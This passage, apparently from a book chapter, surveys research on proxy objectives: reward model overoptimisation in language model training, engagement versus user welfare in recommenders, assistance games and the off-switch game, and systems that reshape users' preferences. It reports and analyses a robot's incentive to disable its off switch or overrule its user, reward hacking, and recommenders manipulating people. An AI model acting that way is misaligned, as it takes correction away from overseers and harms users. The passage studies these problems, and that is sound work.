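Gao and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall with the reward models that developers use to train chat assistants. Collecting enough human ratings to trace the curve would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used its choices between 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised answers for the small models' scores and scored the results with the gold model.

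They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of drift from the original model. The gold reward, starting from zero, followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × ln d)

α measures the initial benefit of optimisation and β how quickly it turns into harm. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

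With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of 10 answers gains 0.83, and picking the best of 148 gains 1.00, which is the maximum. Picking the best of 22,000 gains only 0.75, even though the small model's score is higher still. Most of the benefit therefore comes from mild optimisation, and stopping somewhat too early loses little of it.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They argue that well-behaved noise cannot explain the fall, because it would only slow the rise. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

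Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores could withstand more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. The penalty for drift acted only like stopping early and did not raise the gold reward at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, developers who use the penalty still have to work out where to stop.

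*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better as the true reward, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted these well. Correcting the objective for answer length did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

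Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far one can safely optimise with a given amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. Once K exceeds ln M, the comparisons contain too little information to tell the best answers apart, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

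The experiment supported the theory's prediction about data. For the smallest reward model, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57.1% for M itself. The logarithm without the square root explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The theory also implies that a developer using best-of-n with twice as many comparisons can usefully choose among about twice as many answers, because drift grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

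Aouad and colleagues did not test their law on human preferences or on a model trained by reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) goes beyond the evidence when it describes the over-optimisation results as proof of Goodhart's law, because all three of these experiments used another model in place of people. This substitution probably makes the results look better than they would with real users. Gao and colleagues point out that human raters may choose answers that only seem to match what they want, and an experiment that treats the gold model's score as the truth cannot detect when this happens.

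### Popular and niche items

A company that predicts every click perfectly can still fail to measure how much users value what they click on. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) isolates this problem in a model where a platform recommends items to a user who visits repeatedly. An item's appeal to her on a given day is its lasting value to her plus a random term for her mood. At each visit she picks the most appealing option, which may be to leave, so she makes no mistakes.

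With a standard distribution for the random term, two items with values v₁ and v₂ give

engagement = (e^v₁ + e^v₂) / (1 + e^v₁ + e^v₂)

utility = ln(1 + e^v₁ + e^v₂)

Engagement is the probability that the user picks either item, and utility is the expected appeal of whatever she chooses. Two popular items worth 1 each give an engagement of 2e/(1 + 2e), or about 0.845, and a utility of ln(1 + 2e), or about 1.862. The 1 in 1 + 2e is e^0, which represents the option of leaving, with a value of zero.

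A small share of users would get much more from niche items, but the platform does not know who they are. A policy that maximises engagement shows everyone popular items. Besbes and colleagues propose a policy that at first shows a mix of popular and niche items and learns from each user's choices. With a discount factor of 0.999 per visit, this policy raises utility by 53.7% and lowers engagement by 0.011%.

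The loss in engagement is easy to reproduce. Suppose users who are not fans value niche items at −1, so that the average value over all users is zero. If the platform shows such a user one popular and one niche item, her engagement falls from 0.845 to 0.755 (10.6%). With a discount factor of 0.999, the first visit makes up a thousandth of total engagement, so one mixed screen on that visit lowers the total by about 0.011%.

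The gain in utility comes from Besbes and colleagues' assumption that a fan values a niche item at (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of users who are fans. This value grows without limit as fans become rarer. Each fan values a niche item 99 times as much as a popular one if one user in 100 is a fan, and 999 times as much if one in 1,000 is. Averaged over all users, the fans' value is p × (1 − p)/p = 1 − p, which approaches 1 as p shrinks, and 1 is 53.7% of the original utility of 1.862.

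The next table compares this assumption with a fixed value of 3. In both cases, everyone values popular items at 1, and once the platform has found the fans, it shows them two niche items. The figures leave out the small loss from finding the fans.

| Share of fans | Value to a fan, (1 − p)/p | Gain in average utility | Gain if the value is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 42.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 52.5% | 1.0% |
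| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 53.6% | 0.1% |

If the value to each fan is fixed, the gain shrinks along with the number of fans. Besbes and colleagues also tried a version with Pareto tails, but a Pareto distribution has no upper limit either. It is hard to believe that every niche becomes more valuable to its fans in exact proportion to its rarity, although some people do care enormously about things most others ignore, such as a support group for a rare disease. Averaging the fans' 999 with everyone else's 1 also assumes that different people's utility can be measured on a common scale.

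When values are bounded, exploring still reduces engagement only slightly, because the popular item on the mixed screen keeps most users engaged. Engagement also remains a poor measure of how much a fan gains. For a fan who values niche items at 3, switching from two popular items to two niche ones doubles utility, from 1.86 to 3.72, but raises engagement only from 0.845 to 0.976. If she valued them at 99 instead, her utility would be nearly 100, but engagement would rise by only another 0.024.

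However, bounded values remove most of the conflict between engagement and utility. Suppose one mixed screen is enough to identify the fans, and the platform plans about 1,000 visits ahead. With a niche value of 3, exploring then raises total utility if more than about one user in 4,000 is a fan, and raises total engagement if more than about one in 1,500 is. The best policy differs between the two objectives only when the share of fans lies between these figures. But a platform that maximises engagement at the current visit would show the mixed screen only if at least 44% of users were fans. At realistic values, then, considering only the current visit causes more of the loss than using engagement as the measure.

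Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, show that optimising for the short term can lose considerable utility even when the system measures utility perfectly and no item is worth more than 2 to anyone. In their example, six users share three content providers, and a provider leaves the platform if fewer than two users visit in a period. Matching every user to her favourite provider gives a total utility of slightly over 10 in the first period. But the third provider gets only one visitor and leaves, so that user gets nothing from then on and the total stays slightly above 8. If the system instead sends two users to their second choice, which they like almost as much as their first, all three providers stay and the total remains just under 10. The long-run gain of almost 25% comes from one user in six, who keeps a provider worth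 2 to her instead of getting nothing.

### When a proxy is good enough

An engineer could reply that every measure has flaws and that an imperfect one is usually better than none. A simple calculation supports this. If a score has a correlation of only 0.2 with utility, and the errors are normal and independent, the top-scoring post out of 1,000 will on average have a utility 0.65 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect judge choosing the better of two random posts would do slightly worse, at 0.56. A feed has thousands of candidates, so even a weak proxy can benefit its users a lot.

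*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) notes that most known cases in which AI systems exploited a flawed objective were benign, and that designers could typically fix the objective afterwards. But it proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes.

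Whether a proxy is good enough thus depends partly on how hard the system optimises it and partly on which goods are currently scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a small improvement in an incomplete objective makes the person better off if the objective covers the goods with the highest current sensitivity and the system gives up unmeasured goods only when that serves the objective. In the recommender example, a good's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its current level. Revenue and engagement quality start with a sensitivity of 0.5, and diversity and wellbeing with 0.07, so the designers' objective is right at first. When utility peaks, all four sensitivities are equal, and from then on the same objective is wrong. Designers who replace it in time can keep improving people's lives, even though no single version covers everything.

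A system could instead hold the unmeasured goods fixed, so that any gain in the objective would be a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult, because the designers would have to protect many goods that they may not have identified.

The usual commercial argument is that users will eventually leave a product that serves them badly. Mladenov and colleagues assume something similar in their model, where a platform maximises long-term engagement by maximising users' utility. If that were true, a company could rely on retention and would not need to measure anything else. But in their own example, the company has to look far enough ahead to notice that a provider is about to leave. And in the niche example, a user who would keep visiting for popular items gives the company little sign of how much more utility she could have had.

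To find out where optimising a proxy stops helping, a company needs an independent measure of utility, even if it is too expensive to use for every user. The company could try several strengths of optimisation, as Gao and colleagues did with best-of-n, each on a small group of users, and apply the independent measure to each group. It cannot find the turning point from the proxy's score, because that score rises both before and after it.

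## Inferring users' interests from their behaviour

An independent measure of utility would show a company where its proxy goes wrong, but someone would still have to rewrite the objective each time. To avoid this, Russell proposes a machine that starts out uncertain about the user's preferences and learns about them from her behaviour. This works only to the extent that her behaviour reflects her interests, and only if the system does not change those interests.

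### Assistance games

The formal version of the proposal is called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, which is the person's utility, but only the person knows her utility function. The robot starts with a probability for each function she might have and revises these probabilities as it observes her.

Suppose a notification app starts with a 50% probability that its user dislikes interruptions. Users who dislike them dismiss 80% of notifications, and other users dismiss 40%. The probability that this user dislikes them rises to two thirds after one dismissal and 80% after a second, so the app may now do better to stop sending notifications. An app that maximises openings would record the dismissals as two missed openings and keep sending notifications.

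Russell counts requests, commands and even inaction as evidence of what a person wants, but he notes that people may act differently because the robot is there. For example, a user might dismiss a message she would have liked to read, to teach the app not to disturb her at dinner. The app would be wrong to infer from this that she wasn't interested in the message.

Several results make the framework attractive. Under certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, its help leaves the person no worse off in expectation. The robot generally avoids changing things when it does not know how much she values them. Even if it knows nothing about her preferences, it will take actions that give her more options.

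### The off-switch game

The best-known result concerns whether a machine will let people correct it. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot achieve that objective once off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines what changes when the robot is uncertain about the objective. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the switch.

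Suppose the action is worth +1 to the user with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let an unerring user decide | +1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Deferring to the user adds 0.4 because she blocks the action exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational user is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because her decision reveals which it is.

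Now suppose the user makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e. At e = 0.4 this equals 0.2, which is no better than acting at once. A robot that always acts is also wrong 40% of the time, so whichever party errs less often should decide. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would overrule a user who erred 10% of the time. This is the right policy if the robot's confidence is justified, but if that confidence comes from a faulty model, the user can no longer correct the fault.

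Equal error rates for all decisions are unrealistic, since people take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also model a user who allows an action of utility U with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. (Here e is the mathematical constant. The formula has the same shape as the one for raters' choices in RLHF.) With β = 1, she errs 27% of the time when 1 unit is at stake but only 5% of the time when 3 units are. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

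σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the user is to allow an action when its utility rises slightly. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if a random event, such as lightning, overruled it. The robot therefore does better to defer when it is very uncertain and the user's decisions follow her interests closely. Neither condition holds when a self-driving car takes a toddler to preschool alone, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

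*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics determine the robot's choice. It calls the normal distribution and the error formula above typically unrealistic.

A designer cannot guarantee deference by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had many actions to choose from, as a feed does when it chooses among thousands of posts.

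Their model also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information. If it had other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. With a mute button, the company does have another source, a log of everything else the user has done.

### Errors in one direction

The user in these calculations is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one. People who use feeds may err mainly by accepting videos they later regret. Suppose a user accepts every video she will be glad to have watched and half of those she will regret. With the same 60:40 odds, letting her decide yields 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, compared with 0.2 for playing every video without asking. But a system that assumes she never errs will count every accepted video as good, when only 75% (0.6 / 0.8) are. Collecting more of her choices will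 increase the confidence of the system's estimates without correcting this error.

Russell accepts that a machine has to allow for how people actually think. This requires a model of their errors, which behaviour alone does not provide. If a user watches two hours of videos every night, this is equally consistent with loving the videos and choosing well, or with preferring to be asleep and choosing badly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve this ambiguity, so the machine also needs some assumption about people's errors that does not come from their behaviour.

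### When longer sessions mean less value

One such assumption is that people have two sets of preferences. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A well-meaning host who refills it could make things worse. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to maximise users' utility, so none of the harm in their model comes from greed.

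In the model, a user's considered judgment decides whether to open the app, but impulse can keep her there. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to her while she still wants more.
- W is the value of what she could be doing instead during the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants another.
- p is the probability that an item appeals enough to impulse to carry her on to the next one, whatever she thinks of it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

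She wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, she consumes another p/(1 − p) on impulse, which give her nothing and each cost her W. So

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Take W = 1 and v = 1.6, and compare four feeds.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
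| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.8 | none (she stays away) | 0 |

The second and third feeds produce sessions of the same average length, so a company that sees only that average cannot tell them apart, even though one is worth 4.8 to her and the other nothing. If engineers can change only moreishness, the version with the longest sessions always leaves her with no net benefit. The company's figures keep improving up to that point, and any further increase in moreishness makes her quit abruptly.

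Moreishness is not always bad, because people may also value the content that grips them. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.6 + 0.8p. The best feed for the user then has p = 0.5, with six items per session and a net utility of 4, compared with 3 at p = 0. The feed with the longest sessions has p of about 0.87, with 11.5 items and a net utility of zero. In this example, increasing engagement benefits the user until p reaches 0.5, after which it lowers their net utility.

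Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions is not the best for users, either it is more moreish than the best feed, or people want more items from it but value each one less, as with padded instructional videos. When no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement gives users nearly as much value as possible.

To find out which case it is in, a company could ask users how much of their time they regret. For the third feed above, the user would say three items out of eight. The company should not simply minimise regretted time, since someone who never opens the app regrets none. In the example where v rises with p, even the user's best feed includes one regretted item in six.

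On this model, break reminders would help most where content is very moreish. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, designed a system that learns when to suggest breaks so as to maximise the long-run rate of use. They model interest as falling with use and recovering with rest, so a break now can lead to more use later. Such a system could help a user whose interest has faded, but interrupting someone who loses sleep to viewing and never loses interest would not serve its objective.

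The model optimistically assumes that the user correctly predicts what a visit will be worth and stays away when its value is negative, so she never does worse than zero on average. If she believed that p was 0.5 when it was really 0.8, she would keep opening the app expecting a net utility of 2 and getting −1.

### Temptation and what else the user could be doing

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) apply the same idea to which items people choose rather than how long they stay. Each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really gains from it, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user chooses by a weighted average of the two, and the options include things to do off the platform. They cite a study of Quickflix, a film rental service, in which the order people watched films did not match their queues.

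Recommending only enriching items fails too. One of the three researchers joined Netflix when it still sent DVDs by post, ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher later watched it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

The invented scores below give enrichment a quarter of the weight in her choices.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
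|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Off the platform: gambling | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Off the platform: revising for an exam | 9 | 4 | 5.25 |

If the user's alternative is gambling, which has an enrichment of 1, she will gamble when the platform recommends the lecture. Recommending the science show keeps her on the platform and raises her enrichment to 6. Adding cat videos to the same screen lowers it to 2, because she picks them instead. If her alternative is revising, which has an enrichment of 9, recommending the science show does harm, because she watches it instead of revising. The lecture is then the best recommendation, because she will turn it down and go back to revising.

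The platform should therefore recommend the one item that maximises

P(she picks it) × its enrichment + P(she doesn't) × average enrichment of her alternative

Anwar and colleagues prove that doing this at every step is also best over the whole sequence, if the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment. In practice, the platform has to estimate enrichment and temptation. They assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, because people think more carefully when they rate something than when they pick it. If a user keeps choosing cat videos but rates them poorly, their method attributes the difference to temptation. The method also requires an estimate of how worthwhile the user's time off the platform is, which they suggest getting from short surveys.

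In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method gave users more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. It also did best in a simulation based on real film ratings from the MovieLens website. The MovieLens data don't record which films people were offered and passed over, so Anwar and colleagues had to generate the choices. In both tests, the simulated users chose by the rule that the method assumes, so the results show that the method works if the theory is right, but give little reason to think the theory is right. The researchers expect the method to suit Netflix or YouTube better than X, where seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing. A company that earns money from viewing would also lose revenue whenever its recommendations led a student to stop watching and go back to work.

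*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) goes further by letting the system recommend nothing. In its simulated city, a user who follows a recommendation to a restaurant or museum has to make a trip she cannot undo. One rule makes a suggestion only if the trip is sufficiently likely to be worthwhile. Another does so only if the user's expected regret, compared with the best option available to her, is small enough. Both rules did better than ordinary recommendations in 34 of 35 variations of the settings. In the exception, which doubled the system's uncertainty about its predictions, ordinary recommendations left 38% of users worse off than having no recommender. The regret rule, which relied on a single best estimate, left 39% worse off, while the probability rule, which took the added uncertainty into account, left 31% worse off.

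### Experiments on self-control

Some smartphone use seems to come from impulses that people would rather resist. *Digital Addiction* (Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users, in which one group could set daily time limits on their own apps. The limits reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16% over twelve weeks, even though nobody paid them to use less. People whose choices always matched their plans would gain nothing by setting such limits.

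Allcott, Gentzkow and Song paid another group to use the apps less for three weeks. This group continued to use them less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Participants were also only partly aware of their self-control problems, so the model by Kleinberg and colleagues assumes too much foresight. The researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. The experiment measured the reductions in use directly, but the 31% estimate also depends on the researchers' economic model.

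A system that learns from behaviour should give a self-imposed limit more weight than the scrolling it is meant to prevent. This favours users' plans over their impulses, as Kleinberg and colleagues also do. When people plan, they think about the whole day and aren't tempted by the next video. But they can also plan badly. Someone who allows herself ten minutes a day may have forgotten how much she enjoys talking to her sister in the app. If she overrides the limit, she could be acting on weakness or on better information, and the log would look the same in both cases.

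### Collective traps

A user's choices may not show that a product is good for her, even if she has perfect self-control and knows exactly what she wants. Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues demonstrated this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked students how much money they would need to give up an account for four weeks while others kept theirs. On average, users wanted $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. Economists would usually conclude that both products are worth a good deal to them.

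The researchers then asked students about having the other students' accounts deactivated along with their own. Now the average user was willing to pay $28 for this to happen on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. Fear of missing out helps explain the change, because being the only one absent is unpleasant.

Suppose the TikTok averages are one student's values, and a campus where nobody has the app is worth 0 to her. Using the app along with everyone else is then worth −28, and being the only one without it is worth −28 − 59 = −87. She uses it every day because −28 is better than −87. Her behaviour never reveals that she would prefer a campus where nobody has the app, because she can't bring that about on her own.

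An assistance game with one user does not solve this problem. Even if the machine lets her switch the app off and she never errs, she will keep it running, because that is the right choice given what others do. The machine would have to find out what she would choose for everybody, and acting well on the answer would require many people to act together. The dollar figures are a rough guide to what users would want permanently, since they concern four weeks without TikTok on one campus rather than a world without it.

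### Preferences that the system changes

The work discussed so far takes the user's interests as given and asks how well behaviour reveals them. But a system that interacts with people every day can also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this. It gives the person a state of mind θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for an action depends on θ, which the system's actions can change.

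In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time of each exposure, ten exposures earn −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, and doing nothing earns 0. By Bob's original standards, the ten exposures total −1,000. The system therefore scores higher by making Bob easier to satisfy, even though nobody instructed it to manipulate him.

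Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this objective, because they value each click by the user's preferences at that moment. Changing how far ahead the system plans only partly fixes this. The system gains from influencing Bob only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Shorter horizons therefore prevent some manipulation, but they encourage clickbait, because users lose trust in the system only later. Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in simple cases where a person's preferences can change permanently, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change them if the changed person would give higher ratings on average than the unchanged person ever could.

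The alternative is to decide whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers and found a flaw in each.

| Objective | What judges each moment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her preferences at that moment | Encourages making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Her preferences at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Her preferences at the start | Can lock her into them, or leave her later self miserable |
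| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her preferences at that moment, if the system has not changed their course | May allow it to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her present preferences, ignoring the future | Permits clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it |
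| Unambiguous benefit | Every set she could come to have, all of which must accept the result | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward, which judges the system by the user's preferences at the end, resembles the usual form of RLHF, because an answer may already have persuaded or flattered people by the time they rate it. Initial reward, which uses the preferences the user started with, can stop the user from changing their mind, although it looks safest because the system gains nothing by changing what the user wants. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he begins to have doubts.

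Optimizing for initial reward can even push people away from the preferences that reward is based on. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimized for his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it against his will.

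These small invented cases prove that each objective can go wrong, but they do not show that deployed systems often do. They also rely on the reader's sense that something bad has happened to Bob, which is not part of the mathematics. If the example used difficult music that Bob dislikes at first and later loves instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could stay the same, but most people would approve of the outcome. Whether influence is legitimate depends on things the formula leaves out, such as whether the system deceived Bob.

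### Earlier and later selves

Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. If she is giving in to temptation, the models of impulse and judgment support following her first instruction. If she has changed her mind about how to live, those models do not apply, because both instructions express what she really wanted when she gave them.

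*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, examines this choice between selves in decisions such as whether to have a first child. Someone who has never been a parent cannot know what it will be like for her, and becoming one may change her preferences in ways she cannot foresee. She therefore cannot decide by predicting how well each future would satisfy her. Paul suggests that she ask instead whether she wants to discover who she would become. A company could not infer the answer from logs of her behaviour, and would have to ask her before the change.

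In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves much like members of a group. He argues that she should choose what maximises a weighted average of their utilities. An engineer can compute this average once somebody has chosen the weights. Suppose Bob's earlier self scores ten exposures at −1,000, his later self scores them at +1,000, and both score doing nothing at 0. The system should then leave him alone only if the earlier self gets more than half the weight. The average also needs a common scale for the two selves, just as adding up clicks does for two users. And when a machine's actions determine which later selves come to exist, it can in effect choose some of the selves whose utilities are averaged.

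Russell concedes most of this. He asks which self the machine should help, and finds it hard to explain how it could ever be rational for a person to change her preferences, since her future self would then be less likely to do what she now wants. Yet he thinks such change is essential, because infants lack the rich preferences of adults and must acquire them from the people around them. He adds that culture and propaganda already mould people's wants in the service of those in power. He presents these as open research problems, and some of his results about assistance games partly help. A robot that avoids side effects and widens people's options is less likely to do lasting damage while it is still wrong about what they want. But widening Bob's options could include introducing him to conspiracy theories.

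Carroll and colleagues respond with the test in the last row of the table, which allows a system to influence someone only if every self she could become would prefer the result to having no system. A good language tutor might pass this test, but Bob's recommender would not. They suggest that when nothing passes, a company should ask whether to build the system at all. Because any possible self can veto the system, however foolish that self is, the test would also stop a system from talking Bob out of his conspiracy theories.

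Designers could also let people state preferences about the change itself, as Alice did when she told her assistant to ignore her future requests. The model by Carroll and colleagues cannot directly represent such preferences, and they recommend extending it. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends and children through changes of mind without a theory of whose preferences count. But a parent or friend who does this well must judge which influences are fair, and an assistant's designers would have to make that judgment for millions of strangers.

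## Testing a feed's objective against its users' wellbeing

A company can test how different versions of its feed affect users' wellbeing even if it cannot settle whose preferences should count. As in a launch test, it gives a new version to a random group of users, but it then asks them and the other users the same questions about their lives. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference too large to be chance probably comes from the feed. Without random assignment, the company would learn little from finding that heavy users are less happy, because unhappy people may turn to the feed for distraction.

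Such tests are hard because users' wellbeing depends mostly on things that happen away from the screen, such as illnesses, pay rises and arguments, and the variation these cause can hide the feed's effect.

### What to ask users

Researchers can ask users about a single post, recent experiences on the platform, the product, or life in general. The table gives typical questions, with results that Cunningham and colleagues gathered from platforms.

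| Subject | Typical question | What changes in ranking have done |
|---|---|---|
| One post | Is this post worth your time? | Good ratings rose 3.3% when Facebook ranked partly by what users would dislike |
| Recent experience | In the last two weeks, has something on Facebook affected you negatively? | Answers often change measurably |
| The product | How satisfied are you with Facebook? | Answers seldom change enough to measure |
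| Mood and life | Over the past two weeks, how often have you felt calm and relaxed? | Answers usually change by less than 0.05 SD |

The questions in the last row come closest to measuring wellbeing, but their answers are the hardest to improve by changing the feed. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found it quite difficult to raise their general wellbeing. Ratings of single posts are easier to improve, but they can mislead, since a user may rate every video highly and still lose two hours of sleep watching them.

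Small changes in wording also affect answers. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

A common measure of wellbeing is the WHO-5, a questionnaire on how often in the past two weeks a person has felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and has found daily life interesting. It suits a hedonist theory of wellbeing better than an objective-list theory. Someone who cares about satisfied preferences might instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The company should choose its main measure before seeing any results. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and the feed affects none of them, it still has about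 a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect.

### How many users the test needs

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The factor of 2 is there because chance affects the averages of both groups.

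| Effect on wellbeing | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 390 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Large platforms run bigger tests than these on clicks, which they log anyway, but they can only get survey answers from people willing to give them.

If researchers ask the same questions before and after the test, they can compare each person's two sets of answers. When those answers have a correlation of 0.7, the comparison roughly halves the number of people needed to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, to about 3,200 per group.

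A test also needs more people when participants drop out or don't follow their instructions. In one experiment described below, 16,823 people completed the first survey and 3,739 completed the last. At that rate, a team that needs 6,300 final answers per group has to recruit about 28,000 people per group. If 15% of each group use the other group's feed, the measured effect shrinks to 70% of its true size, and the test needs about twice as many people.

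Excluding participants who don't follow their instructions would make the comparison less reliable. If people who can't stay away from an app are excluded, the group told to quit is left with those who found quitting easy. Researchers therefore usually compare all participants in the groups they were originally assigned to, and check that both groups answered the last survey at similar rates.

A test that finds no significant effect does not show that the effect is zero. Researchers can tell readers more by deciding beforehand how small an effect would still matter, then reporting the range of effects that fit the data.

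### How long to run it, and against what

A launch test of one or two weeks barely covers the period the WHO-5 asks about, and early effects can reverse, as they did for YouTube's tabloid-style videos. Facebook removed many of the quality terms from some users' ranking formula, mainly those penalizing clickbait and ad-filled pages. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active overall after two years. Keeping a holdout group for longer would reveal more of these reversals, although more people would stop answering surveys.

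The choice of comparison feed determines what a test can show. Comparing a new feed with the old one measures the value of that change, while comparing it with a chronological feed tests the whole ranking system. Neither comparison shows how good a feed designed for wellbeing could be unless someone builds one and includes it in the test.

### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

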